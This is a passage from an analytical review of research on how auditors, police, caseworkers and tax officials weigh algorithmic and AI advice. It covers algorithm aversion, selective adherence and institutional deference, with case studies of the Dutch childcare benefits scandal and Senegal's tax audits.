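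Another possible remedy is to give auditors some control over the system by letting them supply inputs. Ivy College of Business' *Control Issues* introduces research by Kathryn Holmstrom, published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, on how this affects auditors' reliance on AI. Supplying an input could make a system feel more familiar. It would also make the output less independent, because if an auditor enters a mistaken growth rate, the system's valuation will include the mistake, and the auditor may then take the valuation as confirmation.

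### Professional identity

Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with changing skill requirements*, trace the discount to how auditors feel about their own abilities. Audit firms have been praising data analytics and AI skills, which many experienced auditors consider their weak points. These auditors may take this as a sign that the expertise they built their careers on is losing its value, and may discount advice that relies on AI to defend themselves.

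To test this, the researchers ran two experiments with highly experienced auditors recruited through major audit firms in the Netherlands. The auditors worked in person with pen and paper (Moone, 2026, *Study*). They first ranked their professional skills, generally ranking analytical thinking and problem solving near the top and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills and others about their weakest.

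Participants then moved on to what looked like a separate task. A client had estimated the value of an asset by converting its future income into today's money, using a discount rate that inflated the result. A human valuation specialist pointed this out, and only the specialist's reliance on AI varied.

When the specialist had relied heavily on AI, auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight and thought the specialist less competent. This extra discounting disappeared among auditors who had written about their strongest skills. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. The researchers suspect that many auditors feel threatened even without being reminded of their weaknesses.

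This experiment gives real support to the identity explanation. Simple caution is an alternative, since an auditor who has just dwelt on their poor data skills might reasonably feel unable to judge AI-heavy advice and so give it less weight. But writing about their strengths taught auditors nothing about AI and still removed the discounting, which is hard to explain if ignorance was the cause. The identity explanation may not apply to the seniors in the bank experiment, who had only about four years of experience and had not been asked to think about their weaknesses.

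Like the bank's auditors, those who discounted the advice ended up closer to the client's position. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (2026), Peecher and colleagues describe them as less sceptical, because they accepted more of an aggressive estimate. The same article cites a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors believed AI tools risk undermining professional judgement. Resisting AI reduced auditors' scepticism in this task, although they may well think of it as protecting their scepticism.

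The work by Peecher and colleagues also makes the broader finding more credible, because they found discounting with a different task, in a different country, and with a human specialist who merely used AI. The bank, insurance and patent studies share an author, Commerford, and use similar cases and the same kind of measure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent replications would be.

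### Signs of overreliance among auditors

Other research suggests that auditors can rely too much on software, but little of it measures how they respond to a modern AI system. For the 2025 conference paper *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, mostly audit partners and managers at large firms. The interviewees worried about auditors losing skills and described limits their firms had set to prevent it. The firms restricted the tools to narrow tasks and generally made them optional, although managers who chose not to use one had to explain why. Such interviews can reveal firms' concerns and rules, but not how often their auditors accept a wrong answer.

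The older experiments that Seethamraju and Hecimovic review come closer. In a 2011 study by Seow, novices who explored on their own identified more weaknesses in a company's controls than those who relied on a system. In a 2014 study by Dowling and Leech, new auditors who had to use a restrictive system felt they were better auditors because it made the work easy. Both studies involved beginners using conventional decision aids, not language models. The auditors in the discounting experiments had more experience and were weighing one disputed number, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

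The theory of technology dominance, which Seethamraju and Hecimovic use, allows for both. It holds that expertise in a task reduces reliance on a system, while familiarity with the system and the complexity of the task increase it. On this account, the bank's auditors had two reasons to discount Amadeus, since they knew auditing and had never used anything like it. Auditors who use a system every day would not have the second reason.

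A lack of effort could also matter after auditors finish using a tool. Holmstrom and Peters, whose proposed experiments on generative AI still have no published results, predict that automation will weaken auditors' motivation. They reason that people work willingly when they feel in control, capable and connected to others, and that handing a task to a model may reduce all three. They plan to test motivation in junior auditors and the quality of judgement in more senior ones. They will also ask some of the senior auditors to rank things that make work rewarding, to see whether this reverses any harm.

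Peecher and colleagues also study auditors who feel less capable, but they found that these auditors resist AI-supported advice. Holmstrom and Peters expect auditors who use AI to put less effort into their later work. The same auditor could do both, disputing a valuation that rests on AI and then skimming the next file.

### AI and audit quality in real offices

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) provides evidence that audit firms gain from adopting AI. They might gain little if their auditors routinely rejected its good advice. Law and Shen used more than 407,000 résumés to identify when 648 US audit offices, belonging to 163 firms, first hired AI staff between 2011 and 2019. They then compared changes at those offices with changes at offices that had not hired any.

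Offices with AI staff issued more accurate opinions on whether clients could stay in business and on whether clients' internal controls worked. Their clients were also less likely to have to withdraw and correct seriously misstated accounts. These are outcomes of real audits, which none of the experiments can measure. The 11 audit partners whom Law and Shen interviewed agreed that AI had improved audit quality, although they have an interest in saying so because their firms have paid for the technology.

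Hiring AI staff is only a rough sign that an office uses AI. Partners interviewed for *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process*, a 2022 study of the 36 largest US accounting firms, described adoption as highly centralised. If head office supplies the same tools to everyone, an office without AI staff may still be using AI, which makes comparisons between offices with and without AI staff less reliable. Law and Shen's interviewees agreed that firms invest nationally but said that local offices usually decide whether to deploy a tool, which supports using each office's hiring as a measure.

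Offices that hire AI staff may differ in other ways, such as having more money. Law and Shen adjusted for lasting differences between offices and for local conditions. They also used the local supply of AI workers to isolate differences in hiring that an office's own circumstances did not cause. This works only if that supply affects audits through AI hiring alone. Cities with many AI workers might, for example, also have clients whose better accounting systems make them easier to audit well.

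Even if AI did cause the improvement, the auditors could still have been discounting its advice. In the bank experiment's worst case, auditors moved 40% of the way towards the AI's figure, and moving that far towards a sound figure can be much better than having no advice. AI tools also do work that doesn't involve disputing a client's figure, such as scanning every transaction for anomalies. An auditor might readily follow up those anomalies and still resist the system's valuation of a building. Law and Shen's results therefore count against the claim that auditors' aversion makes AI useless, but they can't be used to measure how much more the auditors might have gained by discounting the advice less. Their data also end in 2019, before language models entered audit work.

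### When the advice is wrong

In the discounting experiments, researchers gave auditors advice meant to be sound, so the results don't show what share of wrong outputs auditors catch.

The same habit can be costly or useful depending on who is right. Suppose, in the bank case, that either the specialist's figure or management's is exactly correct. Let *p* be the probability that the specialist is right and *w* the share of the $28 million gap that the auditor proposes to correct. If over- and understatements are equally bad, the expected error in millions of dollars is

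$$28\,[\,p(1-w) + (1-p)\,w\,]$$

With the structured client process, the weight *w* was about 0.71 for the human specialists and 0.40 for the AI. If the specialist is right 90% of the time, the expected error is about $9.4 million at a weight of 0.71 and $16.2 million at 0.40, so discounting the AI increases the expected error. If the specialist is right only 30% of the time, discounting reduces the expected error from about $16.3 million to $12.9 million. The two weights give the same expected error when the specialist is right half the time.

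That calculation assumes that auditors would propose the same adjustment whether the advice was good or bad, which nobody has established. Auditors who examined the evidence properly would move far towards a sound figure and hardly at all towards an unsound one. When the advice in an experiment is always sound, researchers can't tell these auditors from ones who would go 40% of the way towards anything a machine produced. They could separate the two groups by rerunning the bank case with unsuitable indices picked by the specialist and good ones picked by management.

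Some of this advice was not clearly sound. The bank's managers had visibly chosen aggressive indices, so auditors had a reason to prefer the specialist's figure. But in the insurance case, management and the specialist disagreed about how much people would travel after the pandemic, which nobody could be sure of in 2022. The audit managers who gave the AI less weight than human specialists treated the same evidence inconsistently, but that doesn't establish that their final figures were worse.

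The experiments offer even less evidence that experience causes auditors to discount sound AI advice. They recruited experienced auditors, but that alone does not show that experience causes the discount. Commerford and Holman found no significant sign that their result varied with several measures of experience, including years in public accounting and work with AI. With a sample of 98, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

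The lack of tests with wrong advice matters most for the remedies. Fuller explanations and reminders of an auditor's strengths appear to make auditors give more weight to AI-supported advice, which is an improvement when the advice is right. If they have the same effect when the advice is wrong, a firm that adopts them will replace some of its auditors' deference to clients with deference to its own software. Auditors' beliefs about how sophisticated a tool is, and about whether an inspector will read the file, could raise or lower the weight they give its advice.

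## The view that reviewers follow advice that fits their beliefs

On this view, reviewers practice selective adherence: they accept advice that agrees with what they already think and look for faults in advice that doesn't. For example, a tax official who suspects restaurants of hiding cash might open an investigation when the software flags a restaurant, but question the data when it flags a dentist. Selective adherence could explain both responses, although the first looks like automation bias and the second like algorithm aversion.

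### Three Dutch experiments

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this idea through survey experiments in the Netherlands, in which people responded to a written case instead of using a working tool. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The second and third studies also tested whether people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype.

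| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it matched the stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No significant difference | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No significant difference | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In Study 2, the stereotype had about the same effect whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, so the algorithm did not seem to cause the effect, but it did not remove it.

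A study of this size can compare the two sources only roughly. If 904 people are split evenly into four groups and about half of them follow the advice, the margin of error on the difference between the algorithm's stereotype effect and the expert's is about 13 percentage points. An algorithm could therefore make selective adherence noticeably worse without such a study detecting it. On the same assumptions, the margin for the simpler comparison in Study 1 is about 8 points.

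Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants in Study 3 were more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms because the study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This is plausible, but Study 3 differed from Study 2 in both timing and participants, so comparing them can't confirm it. Civil servants might have resisted the stereotype even before the scandal because of their training or experience with real cases. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to test civil servants before the scandal or members of the public after it.

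Even if the scandal was the cause, it may have changed how the civil servants answered the survey more than how they make decisions at work. Someone who has just read months of news about officials discriminating against minorities can probably guess the purpose of a survey about a minority case. It is also possible that nothing changed and Study 3 missed a modest effect by chance.

The null results for automation bias in all three of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies don't show that officials catch a machine's errors. The studies tested whether people follow a machine more than they follow a human expert, which is a version of the source test. If 70% of participants followed the prediction despite the contrary evidence, whether it came from a machine or an expert, the test would find no automation bias.

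### Dutch police officers

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, looked at professional judgement instead of stereotypes. In May and June 2021, 124 Dutch police officers responded to up to three written scenarios: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, they had to choose between two places where they could help close off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the places.

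The researchers had asked officers beforehand which place they would expect to be right. Cash-machine robbers, for example, almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so a place near the motorway fitted professional judgement better than the alternative. Some recommendations came with a short explanation, for example that robbery suspects often flee by motorway. The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

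| Recommendation | Average trust without explanation | Average trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted recommendations that agreed with their judgement about 0.38 points more than those that didn't, after statistical adjustment. Explanations made no significant difference. Even the recommendations that contradicted officers' judgement scored above the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

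The evidence on what officers did is weaker still. The main analysis linked agreement to trust, and trust to following the recommendation. It didn't directly compare how often officers followed recommendations that fit their beliefs and ones that didn't. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. If agreement affected choices only through trust, a 0.38-point difference in trust would raise the share of officers who follow a recommendation from 50% to only about 52%. Agreement may also affect choices directly, but this analysis doesn't measure that.

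The result on explanations is also uncertain. On average, explaining was associated with a 0.13-point gain in trust, but the uncertainty ranges from a slight loss to a gain of 0.40 points, so the experiment can't rule out that explanations matter as much as agreement does. In the insurance experiment with audit managers, a fuller explanation appeared to close the gap between the AI and human specialists, but neither result is strong enough to settle the matter.

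In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) similarly found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage advice more when it matched their own judgement. This makes the finding about trust more credible because it held for a different profession and task.

### Agreement and influence

People agree more often with advice that fits their beliefs even if they give all advice the same weight. Suppose that 70% of inspectors would close a certain site without any advice, and that a tool's recommendation changes the decisions of 10% of all inspectors, whichever option it recommends. If the tool recommends closing the site, 80% close it. If it recommends leaving the site open, 60% still close it, so only 40% follow the tool. Agreement is twice as high in the first case, although the tool had the same influence in both.

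Strictly, selective adherence means that advice influences people more when it fits their beliefs. To detect this, researchers need to know what people would have decided without advice. Selten and colleagues included a group that received no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it did not bear on their preregistered hypotheses. The stereotype effect in Study 2 may have the same ambiguity, since people who hold a stereotype would probably make more decisions in line with it even without advice.

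Nobody appears to have repeated the Dutch experiments exactly, but the closest later test does include a group without advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from a machine-learning model that either ignored gender and nationality or strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had and asked for their own preferences before they chose.

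The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. Those working without AI favoured women, those using the fair model favoured neither sex, and those using the discriminatory model favoured men. Their stated preferences also affected their choices, but no more with AI than without it. Advice and prejudice each seem to have affected choices without strengthening the other's effect, as in the example of the inspectors.

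*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that a discriminatory AI model pushed professionals towards discrimination that their unaided colleagues did not show. This counts against the idea that people use AI mainly as an excuse for what they already wanted to do. The European Commission, whose researchers led the work, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

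HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment from October 2025 in which 528 people screened job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when that bias was moderate. This also counts against the view, because biased recommendations would change people's decisions less if people followed only advice that suited them.

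### Child welfare teams in Colorado

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) recorded real meetings in a Colorado county, with the county's permission. In these meetings, a team of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate each one. The transcripts show how officials reason their way into accepting or rejecting a machine's advice, which survey experiments can't show.

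For some of the reports, the team also had a risk score from 1 to 20, which it was supposed to open after reaching an initial decision. A statistical model, not a language model, computed the score from records of the family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits. The score showed how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years, with a 20 meaning a 35% chance.

When the score agreed with the team's decision, the caseworkers noted this and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, and it's not the opposite [...] you're good." Scores near the middle of the scale frustrated the teams, and one caseworker called them useless.

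When the score differed from their own judgment, the teams looked for reasons it might be wrong. They closed one report despite a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. They thought another score was too high "probably because of the alcohol", although the parents had been sober for two weeks.

Some of this was good reasoning. The model did not use the new report, so a team that had just read about a fresh injury had important information that the model lacked. But the same gap affected every score, including those the teams accepted without comment. The caseworkers also relied on guesses about how the model worked. For instance, they expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. This difference in scrutiny is the best evidence for the belief view, because it comes from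 real decisions and does not depend on comparing rates of agreement.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and in both cases a team that had planned to take no further action decided to have the allegations investigated. An alarming score can apparently change a team's mind when a mistake might leave a child in danger. The study did not follow what happened to the children, so the transcripts can't show whether the teams were right to keep their first opinion in the other cases. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new to them.

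*Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in which caseworkers at public employment agencies received predictions of how long each job seeker would stay unemployed. The caseworkers updated their beliefs more readily than the Colorado teams had, and they changed how they worked, though not in the way the agencies had intended. Perhaps they had weaker opinions about how long a stranger would stay unemployed than the Colorado teams had about a child they had just discussed for ten minutes.

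### Errors that the reviewer shares

Trusting a tool more when it agrees with you is often sensible. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a tool gets 90 right. Their agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct if they tend to be wrong about different cases.

| Cases out of 100 | Mistakes unrelated | Reviewer shares all the tool's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
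| They agree and are right | 72 | 80 |
| They agree and are wrong | 2 | 10 |
| They disagree and the tool is right | 18 | 10 |
| They disagree and the reviewer is right | 8 | 0 |

If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, an answer that both give is right 97% of the time, and a reviewer who sticks to their own judgement stops 8 of the tool's 10 errors. If the reviewer shares all the tool's mistakes, they stop none of them, even though the reviewer and the tool are each as accurate as before. A human check therefore removes only the errors that the reviewer would not have made themselves.

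A reviewer who sticks to their own judgement gets 80 cases right, the same number as without the tool, because they reject every correction it offers. Selten and colleagues make this point about fairness. Officers who overrule surprising advice can correct a faulty system, but advice from a system that engineers have carefully freed from bias is unlikely to change a biased officer's mind.

A tool that learns from an office's past decisions is likely to share the office's mistakes. If inspectors have long searched small building firms more thoroughly than large ones, their records will contain more violations by small firms. A tool trained on those records will then rank small firms as riskier, and the inspectors will find the ranking convincing.

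There is a little direct evidence that people accept an AI's errors when they share them. In *When two wrongs don't make a right*, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, and they aligned more closely with the AI's advice when it mirrored flawed human judgement. The sample is small, and estimating a percentage is a narrower task than reviewing a file.

In a better test of auditors or tax officials, researchers would plant some errors that fit the participants' expectations and others that don't, then compare how many of each the participants catch. They would have to record those expectations well before the task. *Bias in the Loop* used a similar delay in an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Some of them answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task.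 The test proposed here would need questions about the companies instead.

Agencies often judge whether the human check works by how frequently staff overrule the tool. That record contains only disagreements, so it leaves out every error that the staff and the tool share. To find those shared errors, an agency has to give a random sample of the cases on which they agreed to someone who has seen neither conclusion.

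## The view that institutions make officials defer: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An official can follow a risk score without believing it. The screen may show only the score, the rules may let the official confirm a suspicion but not drop it, or managers may punish missed fraud and ignore harm to honest people. On the institutional view, arrangements like these cause most deference, and officials working under them will behave alike even if they have very different opinions of computers.

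The effect of punishment is simple to calculate. Suppose an official has to pursue or clear a family that the software has flagged. Clearing a fraudster costs the official *B*, in blame or a missed promotion, while pursuing an honest family costs the official *A*. If *q* is the probability of fraud, pursuing the family is the better choice for the official whenever

$$q > \frac{A}{A + B}$$

If *B* is 19 times *A*, the threshold is 1/20, and the official does best by pursuing even families that are almost 95% likely to be honest. Such an official may already know that most of the software's flags are false, so training in the software's weaknesses would not help much.

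*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection in the United States, argues that officials who are short of time default to an algorithm's recommendation, so their work shifts from analysing cases to verifying outputs and handling exceptions. Using national records from 2010 to 2023, it estimates that when agencies adopted screening algorithms, the number of investigations did not rise, but the share in which investigators confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. This could have happened because officials followed scores to the wrong families, or because investigators started to demand stronger evidence.

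The Dutch childcare benefits scandal offers more detail about what officials saw and what they could decide.

### How the benefit worked

The Netherlands introduced the childcare benefit in 2005 and put its tax authority in charge of paying it and enforcing its rules. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws mainly on official investigations, the state covered up to 96% of the cost of registered childcare for parents on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. The tax authority paid in advance and calculated the final entitlement later, so parents who had received too much routinely had to pay some of it back.

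Small mistakes could turn an ordinary debt into a ruinous one. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, or parents paid their share of the bill late or only in part, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

A low-income family that receives 96% of its €8,000 annual childcare bill in benefits gets €7,680 and has to pay €320 itself. A high-income family that receives 33.3% of the same bill gets €2,664. If each pays €100 too little of its own share, the low-income family may have to repay €7,680, almost three times the €2,664 that the high-income family may have to repay.

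When officials had labelled parents as fraudsters, the authority by default also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking, if the parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. These parents could not repay in instalments. In the example, only the poorer family would cross the €3,000 threshold. According to Amnesty International, the authority used this threshold solely to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

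### From risk score to manual review

In 2013 the authority adopted what it called a risk classification model, which was a scoring system rather than a language model. Its developers had compared past applications that were correct with ones that were not. The model gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors and added them up to get a risk score. The more an application resembled those the authority had previously classed as inaccurate, the higher its score. The model was also partly self-learning, so it could change with experience without programmers making each change.

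One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because asking whether someone is a Dutch citizen sorts people by nationality, even if it does not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

The authority automatically approved applications with low scores. An official manually reviewed those with the highest scores, and payments to the family stopped as soon as the model selected its application. The official could ask the parents for more evidence and could label the application fraudulent. Officials could correct a false flag, but they never saw the low-scoring applications, so they could not catch any that the model should have flagged.

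The reviewing officials received no information about why a score was high. Amnesty International, a campaigning organisation, stressed this when it published its findings, but it took the claim from a July 2020 report by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the country's privacy regulator.

An official who doesn't know the reason for a score can't judge whether it deserves attention. If the screen had shown that an applicant's foreign citizenship had raised the score, the official could have disregarded that part. Knowing only that the model had selected the application, the official had to search the whole file for something wrong, and in this scheme a missing signature counted. The Colorado child welfare teams could at least dispute a score they disliked, even if they sometimes guessed wrongly at the reasons for it.

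The parents might have cleared up a misunderstanding, but they did not know what to explain either. When they asked which information was false or which document was missing, the authority consistently refused to say.

The score also measured the risk that an application was inaccurate, rather than the risk of fraud. An official who found a missing signature had confirmed an inaccuracy, and could then label the parent a fraudster however trivial the mistake. In such a case the model's prediction was correct and the official had checked it, but it was unjust to treat an inaccurate form as evidence of dishonesty.

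### The blacklist and the misread mark

The authority also kept a central database of fraud signals, widely known as the blacklist, and a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (2025), Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe analysed both much as engineers analyse an accident, looking for faults in how the parts of the organisation worked together. They relied heavily on a 2021 investigation by the accounting firm PwC. They also searched the case documents with a tool built on the language model GPT-4 and reviewed its output themselves.

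Several divisions of the tax authority could add or change signals in the central database, and each followed its own standards. Caseworkers couldn't tell who had registered, altered or acted on a signal, so they had no good way to judge how much to trust it.

The monitoring list created a feedback loop. Once a person was on it, one of several risk models flagged any signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

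The problem is the same as with the inspectors who searched small building firms most thoroughly. Suppose that 10% of 1,000 listed families and 10% of 1,000 unlisted families make a mistake on their applications. Officials check all the listed families but only a tenth of the others, so they find 100 mistakes in the first group and about 10 in the second. If developers then treat every unchecked application as correct, the listed families appear ten times as likely to make mistakes.

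Every official in this example judged every file correctly, so the loop doesn't require anyone to defer to a machine. If officials also accept some false flags, their errors enter the training data and make the loop worse. Testing a model on the same records won't reveal the problem, because a model that singles out the listed families will appear accurate. Enbergs and colleagues do not estimate how many Dutch families the loop affected.

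They also describe an internal mark called "1x1", which meant that a case needed further assessment. The authority put it by default on the cases of people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return, before anyone had assessed those cases. Staff at the national debt collection centre had the wrong information about the mark and took it as proof of fraud, so they believed that these people had no right to a personal payment plan.

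This resembles automation bias, but the mark was an administrative default, not a model's prediction. Whether the staff relied on it too much depends on whether they could have discovered their mistake, and people whose own organisation has misinformed them may have little reason to check.

### Findings, fines and compensation

The National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in August 2017, and the wider scandal became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice and that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality. This publicity may have made Dutch civil servants warier of a stereotype in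 the survey experiment described earlier.

The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of applicants' nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 over the blacklist. Both fines concerned the data the tax authority held and how it processed them, and did not depend on how its officials responded to a score.

The exact number of victims is unknown, but one common estimate is that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 parents as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. By the time of Amnesty's report in October 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more.

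Compensation eventually went to 44,000 people. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises a June 2026 investigation by the newspaper NRC, which spoke to seven people closely involved and obtained internal emails and memos. According to NRC's sources, at least 20,000 of the recipients were not really victims. Those recipients received at least €30,000 each, or at least €600 million in total.

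These parents had qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their benefit without first sending them a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many had received such letters. The Government Audit Service confirmed in 2026 that records of the letters existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy. But according to NRC's sources, the ministers responsible had blocked officials from using the records because they feared being accused of again treating citizens unfairly.

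The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could reach a well-founded figure without reassessing every file, and that it had chosen to believe parents because the records were widely assumed to be incomplete. Its caution about the figure is reasonable, because the letters alone don't prove that all 20,000 parents were treated properly. A parent who received one may still have lost the benefit unfairly.

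If the sources are right, at most 24,000 recipients were victims, which is close to the older estimate of 26,000. The two figures use different criteria, so they may be close only by coincidence. The number of people compensated is a poor measure of how many people the authority wrongly accused, and an even worse measure of how many officials deferred to a score.

The compensation scheme also gives the institutional view some support, although no algorithm was involved. Officials approved a claim despite having evidence that it was wrong, because their superiors had decided what they could take into account.

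### How much of the harm was deference?

Amnesty International itself describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. The families suffered several kinds of harm, most of which did not depend on an official believing the model's score.

| What happened | What brought it about | Could deference to a score have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stopped when the model selected an application | Procedure | No, since the official had not yet reviewed it |
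| An official labelled a parent a fraudster | Manual review | Yes |
| The authority reclaimed a whole benefit over a small mistake | The law, as the authority and the courts read it | No |
| Parents could not repay in instalments | The €3,000 rule or the misread mark | Not directly |
| Officials investigated all applicants of one nationality | Officials' own searches | No |

Much of the harm came from the law on repayment. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, had warned that leaving out a hardship clause could lead to grave injustices, but parliament passed the law without one. The Council is also the country's highest administrative court, and for years it upheld demands for full repayment. In October 2019 it ruled that the existing law allowed smaller, proportionate demands, and some legal scholars have argued that the law had always allowed them. The judges who approved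 the harshest demands did not rely on a risk score.

Politicians had also pressed the tax authority to find fraud, and they tightened enforcement in 2013 after a Bulgarian gang defrauded the benefits system. The authority then had to show that its new detection methods, including the model, recovered enough money to pay for themselves. This gave the organisation a reason to keep money it had wrongly reclaimed. But the calculation at the start of this section depends on what happened to an individual official who cleared too many families, and this evidence doesn't establish that.

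Some of the discrimination came from officials' own searches. After an alert about possible fraud by 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, at least 97% of whom were not the subject of the alert. Officials also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". People who held such views had not needed a score to act, though they may have welcomed one that matched their views.

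Even without the model, a family that the authority picked for some other reason could still have lost everything over a missing signature. The model had more effect on which families the authority picked. It gave higher scores to people without Dutch citizenship, so they faced more reviews and more suspended payments, under the same harsh rules as everyone else.

Deference to a score could therefore have added to the harm mainly in the manual review. Measuring it would require knowing how often officials approved applications that the model had selected, but Amnesty's account of the review process does not give this override rate. The rate alone would not be enough, because a good model would select many applications with real mistakes, and officials would be right to confirm those. Someone who had not seen the scores would also have to recheck a sample, as with errors that staff and a tool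 share.

The Dutch case is evidence of conditions that encourage deference, but it doesn't show how often officials deferred. Officials were given a suspicion about a family with no reason for it, the family's payments had already stopped, and the officials' employer needed to recover money. It would be surprising if no officials had deferred under those conditions, but the share who did could have been small or very large.

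### Tax inspectors in Senegal

Tax inspectors in Senegal had more freedom to ignore an algorithm, and they often did. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which inspectors selected half of the country's annual programme of company tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The audits the algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47% less evasion than those the inspectors selected. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

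In an earlier version, Bachas and colleagues reported a gap of 18 percentage points and 89% less evasion. The current figures, 17 points and 47%, appear again in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), which records that a World Bank team reproduced the results computationally. That is a good reason to use the current figures, although rerunning an analysis can't rule out problems in the design of the experiment.

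The design was unusually open, and *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. The algorithm was a fixed formula, not a language model or other machine learning. It compared companies' tax declarations with customs records, government payments and other outside data. A company scored highly if, for example, it declared less revenue than its imports implied, or an abnormally low profit margin for its industry. The researchers explained the indicators to inspectors in a written note and presented the algorithm at a workshop.

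Inspectors could see which cases their own side had selected. The head of the tax administration urged them to work through all their cases in a set order, but the researchers couldn't enforce this, and inspectors' pay and career prospects did not depend on it, so inspectors could easily leave unwanted cases unopened. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the model's selection took effect before an official had looked at the file.

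Inspectors may have audited fewer of the algorithm's picks for reasons other than algorithm aversion. A source test would have shown two groups of inspectors the same companies under different labels, but here the inspectors and the algorithm picked different companies. Inspectors tended to avoid businesses with low turnover, while the algorithm could treat suspiciously low declared turnover as a sign of risk. For desk audits, the programme also included some companies that the researchers had picked at random. These had the same label as the algorithm's picks, "New methods", so inspectors could not tell a high-risk company from a random one.

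For the same reason, the algorithm may not account for all of the 47% difference. Inspectors may have searched less thoroughly, and so found less evasion, when they knew they had not chosen the case. Bachas and colleagues attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. They also estimate that a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. This supports their explanation because it suggests that a more sophisticated formula would not have closed much of the gap.

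The comparison with the Netherlands fits the institutional view, since Senegal's inspectors could ignore the algorithm and often did. But the two tax authorities differed in too many other ways for the comparison to test that view. Senegal's inspectors used their own judgement about where evasion was likely to choose among companies they might know well, while the Dutch officials reviewed families that someone else's model had already selected. A proper test would vary only the institutional arrangement. For example, some officials in one office could see the reasons for a score or decline a case without explanation, while their colleagues could not.

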